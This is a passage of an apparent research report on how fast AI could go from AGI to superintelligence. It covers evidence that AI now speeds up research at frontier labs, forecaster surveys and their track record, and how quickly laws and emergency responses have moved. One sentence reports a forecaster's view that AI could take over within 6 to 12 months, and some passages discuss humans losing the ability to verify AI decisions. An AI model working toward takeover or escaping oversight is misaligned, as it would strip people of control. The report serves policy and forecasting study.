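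Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026) cites both as signs that little time is left in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

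The square root in Cotra's second step also slows the extrapolation. If the uplift rose from 10 to 100, software progress would be at most ten times as fast as before AI. If software supplied half of past progress, overall progress would then be 5.5 times as fast. Five and a half years of progress in one year might be enough to get from AGI to superintelligence, but AI would first have to make researchers another ten times faster, and ideas would keep getting harder to find in the meantime.

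### What the companies count

The companies publish more data about the work AI does than about how much it speeds up research. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software by mid-2026. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, it succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody outside the company has audited these figures, which Anthropic published days after filing to go public.

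The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research, because an engineer might spend as long specifying and checking the code as it would have taken to write it. The amount of code per person is a more useful measure. It was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

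Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated how much of an overstatement it is. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helped with nothing else, and that code and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas formula. The uplift is then

*U* = *M*^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

where *M* is the growth in code and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend on it. The result barely changes if code is easier or harder to substitute for other work. If it is hard to substitute, coding must have become about 23 times as fast, and researchers now spend only 17% of their time on it. If it is easy, coding is only about five times as fast but takes up 83% of their time. The uplift is between 2.7 and 3 in both cases.

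Kwa was less sure that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers his estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job, and allowing for that lowered the uplift to about 2. People also write code they would never have bothered with before, such as a web page Kwa's colleagues built for viewing the dependencies between a project's tasks. His best guess for the uplift from coding agents was 2.5.

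Applied in reverse, Cotra's steps imply that an uplift of 2.5 makes software progress about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. That is within METR's range, but well below its main estimate of 1.9. AI's help with work other than coding could explain some of the gap, as could the better models that Anthropic's staff have used since June. AI may also have caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

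The timing of the increase supports METR's view that other causes mattered at first. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic's code per person was only 2.5 times its old level, which implies an uplift of 1.6 by Kwa's formula. This would have made overall progress no more than about 1.2 times as fast.

OpenAI says its agents now do three days' work for every day its human researchers work (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). The company announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments, but OpenAI expects overall progress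 to lag behind these measures. People still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI's follow-up in November also tracked its models on its own version of the capabilities index, a closer measure of progress than counts of code or experiments.

### Why self-reports run high

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 open-source developers could use AI on some tasks but not on others. AI made them about 20% slower on average, but they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the trial is now poor evidence about AI's usefulness, but it is still a good reason to doubt people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up. METR later could not run a proper trial because developers so disliked working without AI. This suggests that they now benefit from it, but METR could not measure by how much.

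People also confuse speed with value. An AI system might take minutes to build a dashboard that would have taken a researcher two days, but the researcher may never have needed one. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about both in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

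The twelvefold uplift at Anthropic comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji on Slack. METR gave the polls little weight. Cotra finds it striking that they agree with her tenfold estimate, but the agreement is weak support because people who overestimate their uplift could easily give the same number. When an earlier poll put the uplift from Mythos Preview at fourfold, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that a true fourfold increase in working speed was very unlikely.

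### Whether the data show a loop

On a graph of capability over time, a one-off gain would appear as a step, after which the line would return to its old slope. A lasting speed-up would appear as a steeper straight line. If feedback were strong enough to accelerate progress, the line would keep getting steeper.

Mythos Preview scored far above Anthropic's earlier trend in April, but a sceptic could argue that this was a one-time jump rather than a lasting acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the model may simply have been larger, with more training compute than the trend would predict. If so, later models would fall back towards the old pace. Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model released after Mythos Preview, did score within the margin of error of the old trend.

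Another possibility is that Anthropic tunes its models to its internal benchmarks, which would raise their scores on AECI more than on independent tests. The writer Ramez Naam tried to correct for this by converting Mythos Preview's score to the scale of the public index. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with this explanation, though METR prefers other explanations.

The best evidence against a single step comes from Anthropic's newer, unreleased models. They have continued along the steeper line, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. With only the released models, a single step at Mythos Preview fits reasonably well. METR also had Anthropic's data on training compute, which outside sceptics lacked.

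Progress could have both jumped and then continued at a faster rate. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview and a slope afterwards about 1.6 times the old one, which fitted the data quite well. The commenter guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and only recently reached double speed. That would mean the line keeps getting steeper, but with so few models and such large errors, the pattern could also be noise.

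Other sceptics object that they see no such change in their own work. A reader who uses AI every day told Dwarkesh Patel this after he published an essay predicting superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees that current models cannot automate all office work. The sceptics' experience is a good objection to the claim that AGI has arrived, but a weaker one to the claim that AI research has accelerated, because success in that field is easier to measure and staff at AI companies can use models that nobody outside their company has.

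AI progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to a new method, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A similar discovery could explain part of the recent speed-up.

METR's public analysis compares two straight trend lines, so it can show that progress became faster but not that it is still accelerating. Cotra's third step is an indirect argument that the feedback is growing. If ideas are getting harder to find and AI is sustaining a constant doubled pace, then AI must be speeding up researchers more and more. But that speedup could grow just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, in which case progress would never accelerate further.

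The staff polls give a rough check on how strong the loop is. Reported uplift rose from fourfold in March to twelvefold in October. The steeper line on METR's graph rises by about 29 points a year, or 17 points in those seven months, so reported uplift grew by about 7% per point. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimated that the loop needs at least 15% per point to sustain acceleration. If staff exaggerated by the same factor in both months, the 7% would not change. However, the two polls used different methods, the 15% is a rough estimate, and a point on Anthropic's index may not equal a point on Epoch AI's.

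There is therefore stronger evidence for a lasting speed-up, probably caused mostly by AI, than for a loop that accelerates by itself. There is feedback, because Anthropic's models help build their successors, but nobody has shown that each round speeds up research more than the last.

Anthropic's next few models should help to distinguish these possibilities. If progress continues at twice its old rate, their scores will remain on the present trend line. For superintelligence to arrive within a year, as in Cotra's extrapolation, the line would have to become much steeper within months. Outsiders may struggle to see this happen, because the company doesn't release its newest models immediately and they already solve most of the tasks in many benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even public models' research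 abilities are getting harder to measure.

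## What do forecasters expect, and how good is their record?

Forecasts of advanced AI may cover when AGI will arrive, whether AI research will speed up sharply, or how long the move from AGI to superintelligence will take. Most surveys cover only the arrival of AGI, which does not show how quickly superintelligence would follow.

### When AGI will arrive

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies.

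The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047.

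This definition is far stricter than matching the median human. AI could take over AI research long before it outperformed nine tenths of professionals in every other office job, so a median of 2050 doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion much earlier. Panellists also had to predict what other panellists would accept as AGI. This kind of framing is easy to misread, and readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for correcting an earlier error that involved it.

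How a survey defines advanced AI can change the forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that can fully automate every occupation.

The panel also forecast how important AI would be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it would matter about as much as electricity, 24% about as much as agriculture, and 11% about as much as the rise of humans. Superintelligence would presumably belong in the last category, but the forecasts don't cover how quickly AI would get there.

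### Whether AI research will speed up sharply

METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the same institute, asked eight experts and ten superforecasters directly about acceleration. METR chose the experts for their experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and warns that the group is not representative. Only one of the experts had a doctorate in computer science.

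They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period ending before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If it grew about tenfold a year in those six years, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for the past decade, matching that growth in two years would require a thousandfold increase each year.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Both groups thought a sharp acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely, and expected any speed-up to come mainly from improvements made after a model's main training.

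METR also asked how the forecasts would change if AI reached certain milestones. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, while the experts' would barely change, at 20.5%. If AI beat humans on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, neither group's forecasts would change much, because many participants already expected this by 2027. The experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

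The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving in a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For each event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. Experts generally thought a threefold acceleration implied AGI. Superforecasters were divided on that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

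The medians are fragile because there were just 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude. The forecasts also predate METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as in 2024–2025. Progress in 2024–2025 was faster than before, so Anthropic may already be close to three times the 2018–2024 pace. But it would have to keep up that pace for two years, and benchmark scores are only a rough guide to effective compute.

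Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has put the chance of fully autonomous self-improvement by the end of 2028 at about 60%. This differs from a threefold acceleration, because a company could triple its pace with people still in charge of the research, and a fully automated laboratory could still spend most of its time waiting for experiments. Clark can see evidence that outsiders can't, but his company benefits when people believe its technology is advancing quickly.

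### How long the step to superintelligence will take

The AI Futures Project has forecast this step and revised its forecast several times. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has AI automating coding early in 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) set out the numbers behind the scenario. For each milestone, they estimated how long people would need to reach the next one with no help from AI and no added computing power, and how much AI would speed up software progress.

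| Milestone | Median date | Human-only time to the next milestone | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 |
| ASI | April 2028 | – | 2,000 |

Research that would take humans 19 years would take nine months at 25 times the human pace and four weeks at 250 times. The forecast of four months falls between these because the speed-up grows as the research proceeds.

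The median time from superhuman coder to ASI is therefore about a year, but the forecast is very uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range is 2.4 to a million years of human research for the last step, and June 2027 to after 2100 for the arrival of ASI. They later warned that the forecast relies substantially on intuition because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with a model centred on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In this model, better taste can sustain a fast takeoff by itself only if AI's taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's median values it doesn't, so a fast takeoff also requires more computing power or better coding. The new model's median takeoff was slower, and the chance of one as fast as the old median was 38%. Lifland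 himself estimated a 30% chance of going from full automation of coding to ASI in less than a year, and a 60% chance of doing so in less than three. His figures are higher than the model's because the model leaves out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy.

The team also compared its scenario with events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, which would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 because AI had become so much better at programming, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

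In August the forecast dates moved slightly earlier again, but the forecast takeoff became slower. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added the time it takes to train a new model before a software improvement can be used. Halstead also applied a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of his simulations, because he worried that the forecasting model might be missing other delays of this kind.

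METR's report on Anthropic then led forecasters to change their dates much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would also arrive before 2028. They therefore think it quite possible that AI will go from taking over AI research to matching top experts in nearly every field within a year.

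Their methods give different dates. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027, and extending staff reports of uplift gives mid-2028. When they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate of AI's current effect, the median was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required the simulations to match the much weaker effect they inferred for May 2026.

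In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks people who changed their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who once argued for a slow takeoff, now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

### How the forecasts have done

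In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

| Who made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
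| Over 1,000 AI researchers | AI solves a major open mathematics problem around 2054 | September 2026 |
| Most panel forecasters | AI completes 3-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company has $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
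| AI company leaders | Various developments within six months | Within 6 to 18 months |

Superforecasters sometimes expected faster progress than experts and the public did. In the spring 2026 survey, their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

These surveys can go out of date very quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The institute meant this round of questions to shed light on an intelligence explosion, but the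 others it highlighted, about junior hiring, company valuations and data centres, would not show how long an explosion took.

Todd's comparison is informal, because the groups answered different questions and the leaders' remarks were often too loose to score precisely. Better models raise mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue together, so several of the wrong forecasts may reflect a single mistake about the underlying trend. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. This is one reason not to infer from AI's faster-than-expected progress that the experts in METR's pilot were right about extreme events.

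### What the misses imply about takeoff speed

Todd's results are a good reason to distrust forecasts that put major capabilities decades away. They are much weaker evidence that the gap between AGI and ASI will be short. Suppose forecasters expected AGI in ten years and ASI ten years after that. If progress were steady but twice as fast as they thought, AGI would arrive in five years and ASI five years later. To shorten the gap to six months, progress between AGI and ASI would have to be another ten times faster.

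The errors Todd describes in his own forecasts largely fit steady progress. Early in 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between it and the old one. The faster trend continued. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so steady improvement can look like a sudden leap. But he thinks he also gave too little weight to further acceleration.

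The AI Futures Project's latest miss is more relevant, because its model predicts how much AI speeds up AI research. Lifland and colleagues take METR's report to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The model may therefore underestimate the speedup, though they haven't settled on an explanation for the miss.

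It's also hard to tell how much of that surprise came from AI and how much from better measurement. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put AI's effect on research much further behind the scenario than other measures. On the blog Second Thoughts, one of the team had attributed an earlier low rating mostly to a change of mind about the effect's size rather than its growth rate. By November, the team put the effect five months ahead of the scenario, but that figure depends on METR's very uncertain estimate of overall acceleration.

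An early AGI could still be a sign of a fast takeoff if the same things cause both. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, feedback was at least as strong as in the original takeoff forecast in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those that produced a superhuman coder in 2027. The second figure is higher partly because the team assumed that AI that improves quickly at coding would also improve quickly at research taste. Kokotajlo was not sure that early arrival and fast takeoff are really linked. If AGI arrived late, companies would have built up vast amounts of computing power, and the takeoff could be extremely fast. By that reasoning, an AGI that arrived earlier than forecasters expected might take longer to become superintelligent.

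## How fast do institutions adjust, and what must they keep up with?

Forecasts of the time between AGI and ASI run from months to decades. Recent laws, treaty talks and emergencies give a rough idea of how much time institutions would need to respond. A response takes four steps:

- Noticing: officials learn that something has changed and accept that it needs a response.
- Deciding: they choose a response and get it through whatever votes or negotiations it requires.
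- Putting rules into force: the response gains legal effect, and someone gets the staff, money and technical standards to apply it.
- Getting compliance: companies, agencies or states change what they do.

The steps can overlap, as when a company prepares for a law before it applies. But one step often has to wait for another, so speeding up a single step saves less time than it seems to.

Even experts who are looking for a change in the pace of AI progress can take a long time to notice it. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled came about a year after the acceleration seems to have begun. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because a new trend shows up only after several new models. A government that wanted the same quality of evidence during a six-month transition would get it after the transition had ended.

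### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), the law professor Gary Marchant describes the "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than the institutions that govern it. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Marchant argued that the gap was growing because technology was speeding up while legislatures were often deadlocked, regulation was hard to update and courts were slow. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others under no rules.

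In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant recommends "soft law" for AI, meaning codes of conduct, standards and other commitments that no court enforces, though he concedes that it is far from perfect. Soft law mainly shortens the time it takes to decide on rules and put them into force. Because compliance is voluntary, soft law works worst when a company has a lot to gain by ignoring it.

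David Collingridge described a second problem in 1980, which faster procedures would not solve. While a technology is new, it is still easy to control, but people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his account of what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". With most technologies, years separate the two stages, which gives a government time to learn and correct its mistakes. If the transition from AGI to superintelligence took only months, a government might know too little to act at one sitting of parliament and be too late by the next.

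Collingridge recommended keeping options open. According to Genus and Stirling, he thought that many small units left more choices than a few very large ones with specialised, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI depends on a few very large units, and the companies that have paid for its data centres would resist any rule that left those data centres idle. But a regulator can find and inspect a handful of large developers far more easily than thousands of small ones.

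### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is an unusually good case to study because nearly every step has a date. In *AI Act implementation timeline*, Marcelin and Killmayer (2025) trace it back to a 2018 policy paper. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, the European Parliament and the member states agreed on it in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024).

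The EU AI Act's most demanding duties are for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

Legislators therefore took about 32 months to agree on the law, and it came into force eight months later. The high-risk duties will begin 40 months after that. If legislators had agreed on the day of the proposal and nothing else had changed, companies would still have had four years before the duties applied.

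The last stretch is long partly because of the wait for technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to meet the law's requirements. The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025, but Marcelin and Killmayer cite reports that the work would run into 2026. The Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) gives this delay as a reason for the new dates, which should allow the standards to be finished before the duties begin.

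AI also changed while the EU was legislating. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Legislators were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so they could add one. The chapter's duties began in August 2025, according to the Belgian regulator BIPT's timeline, *Application of the AI Act*. A year later, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Enforcement powers thus arrived three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release, and they would probably have taken longer if the EU had needed a new law.

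The EU was much quicker to amend the Act. The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025, negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July, eight months after the proposal. White & Case says the EU separated the amendment from a larger package so that it would take effect before the original high-risk deadline of 2 August. That deadline helped speed up the process. So did the amendment's content, since companies don't have to build or change anything to comply with a postponement.

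The amendment also added a prohibition, which is a better test of speed. Early in 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors. Members of the European Parliament responded by proposing to ban such "nudifier" systems, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), about eleven months after the outcry.

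A day after the EU's ban on AI nudification tools took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned in the week before the ban that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing it. One day is too short to judge a law, but X, unlike these sites, acted without waiting for a ban, blocking Grok from undressing real people soon after the outcry. Frontier developers are also large, well-known companies, so they are likely to respond to pressure more like X than like the nudification sites.

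### Three American states

American states have legislated faster than the EU. California legislators introduced SB 53 in January 2025, the governor signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Legislators introduced it in March 2025 and the governor signed it in December, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, less than six months after it was signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits do not start until 2028, according to the law firm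 Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

These dates make the states look quicker than they were. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. California took almost two years from the introduction of that bill to get a frontier AI law into force, and that law, SB 53, required less. It largely requires companies to publish and follow the kind of safety framework that several leading developers already had. Legislatures can pass a law quickly, and developers can comply with it quickly, when it requires only small changes. If the move towards superintelligence called for something developers strongly opposed, such as a limit on how fast they could scale up automated research, SB 1047 would be a better precedent than SB 53.

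### Talks on autonomous weapons

International rules take longer still. For 13 years, governments have been discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing rules, as The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Experts now have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

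The talks are slow partly because of procedure and partly because some of the governments with the most advanced weapons do not want binding rules. The talks proceed by consensus, so a single government can hold them up. The United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted a binding one.

The leading powers can agree on a treaty quickly when they want one. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the final text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks in July 1963, and it entered into force that October. But they had been discussing a test ban since the 1950s, and the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened them nine months earlier. For AI, governments would have to want a treaty without first having a comparable scare, or have one early enough in the transition to act on it.

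### Two emergency responses

The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. Within a week the US Treasury had asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad assets from banks. The House of Representatives voted down the first bill on 29 September, share prices plunged, and Congress passed a revised version on 3 October. By the end of October, six weeks after Lehman failed, the Treasury had invested $115 billion in eight large banks.

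Several things made this possible. Treasury officials had drafted a plan for rescuing banks that spring. The damage was visible to everyone and grew daily. The response was mainly money, given to a small number of banks that wanted it or could hardly refuse. The law gave the Treasury so much discretion that it could switch from buying bad assets to buying shares in banks without asking Congress again.

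Aviation regulators have acted even faster. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. China grounded the model on 11 March, the EU on 12 March, and the United States on 13 March. The regulators already had the power to ground an aircraft, airlines had no realistic way to disobey, and flight data suggested a link with an earlier crash.

That earlier crash, in Indonesia in October 2018, had killed 189 people. The US regulator afterwards estimated in an internal analysis that the model might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. The response took four and a half months from the first crash, and almost all of that time was spent accepting that the danger justified a grounding.

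Both responses dealt with the immediate danger first and changed the underlying rules later. Congress reformed aircraft certification 21 months after the grounding, and passed its main reform of financial regulation nearly two years after Lehman's collapse. Both responses also followed public disasters, whereas an acceleration inside an AI laboratory might not cause one until late in the transition.

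Speed can also lead to worse decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recounts that Robert Kennedy, who advised his brother, the president, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, thought they would have taken a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

### Which responses fit into which transition

Burtsev's illustrative model of self-improvement produced intervals of roughly half a year, three years and twelve years between AGI and ASI. For each response, the table shows the shortest of these intervals in which it would be finished if it began when AGI arrived.

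| Response | Period measured | Time taken | Shortest transition it fits into |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rescue | Lehman's bankruptcy to first investments in banks (September–October 2008) | 6 weeks | Half a year |
| Grounding of the 737 MAX | First crash to US grounding (October 2018–March 2019) | 4.5 months | Half a year |
| Amendment to the EU AI Act | Proposal to entry into force (November 2025–July 2026) | 8 months | Three years |
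| EU ban on nudifier systems | Outcry to ban (January–December 2026) | 11 months | Three years |
| California's SB 53 | Bill to entry into force (January 2025–January 2026) | 1 year | Three years |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signature to first year of audits (July 2026–2028) | At least 1.5 years | Three years |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bill to entry into force (March 2025–January 2027) | 1.8 years | Three years |
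| EU rules for general-purpose AI | ChatGPT's release to enforcement (November 2022–August 2026) | 3.7 years | Twelve years |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Proposal to application (April 2021–December 2027 or August 2028) | 6.6–7.3 years | Twelve years |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | First talks to deadline for a draft (2013–2028) | 15 years, without a treaty | None |

Only the two emergency responses took half a year or less, and one of them used powers regulators already had. The AI Office and the American states would be in a similar position if their current laws were enough to handle the problem. If they needed new laws, even the EU's fast-tracked amendment would arrive two months after superintelligence.

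Most of the recent laws would fit within a three-year transition, but with less time to spare than it appears. Several of the periods in the table begin with a bill, when legislators had already noticed the problem. Nobody has a test for AGI, and if legislators took a year to recognise that it had arrived, the RAISE Act would come into force with about two months left. The periods also end when most rules take legal effect, before anyone knows whether companies obey them.

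A law can also arrive in time and still be out of date. The AI Act's drafters had to add a chapter because AI had changed in the 19 months between their proposal and ChatGPT. During a three-year passage from AGI to ASI, AI would change far more than that. Legislators could write rules for the AI that existed at the start, only for the rules to take effect when much more capable systems were in use. A twelve-year passage would give them time to write rules, see how they failed and replace them.

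### Whether institutions need to keep up with capabilities

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such comparisons measure institutions against the wrong thing. Their 2025 essay describes AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity. In a guide to the essay on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. Institutions would then have to keep up with the spread of AI's use, and they expect that use to spread much more slowly than AI's abilities grow.

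Narayanan's talk slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide AI's path from invention to social change into four stages, each with its own limit on speed. First, researchers invent a method, but a model that passes the bar exam may be too unreliable for a lawyer to use. Second, companies turn the model into products, which they have to test for safety. Third, individuals take time to learn to use the products. Finally, organisations, laws and norms adapt. Factories, for example, had to reorganise their work before they gained much from electric power. By this account, AI will transform society over decades, and institutions will have many chances to influence how it does so.

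Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but most may ignore it. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Narayanan cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

Those figures are now old, and use has grown a lot. The leading model providers' revenue rose fivefold in a year, which would be hard to explain if their customers were only experimenting. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 American and British scientists. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. Scientists probably adopt such tools earlier than most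 workers, and people often overestimate how much time AI saves them.

The same survey supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that even if AI use spreads quickly, its effects on society may take much longer. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that speeding up the early stages of research moves the bottleneck to later ones, such as testing and checking.

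Rapid adoption is also a problem if people cannot check what the AI does. Shehu, an AI researcher at George Mason University, argues that AGI is arriving as a gradual loss of the human ability to verify decisions. She thinks preparedness depends on how quickly institutions can integrate and oversee AI, regardless of what a laboratory's best model can do. On this view, slow diffusion helps by giving institutions time to learn, and employers who rush to adopt AI reduce that time.

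### Systems used inside a laboratory

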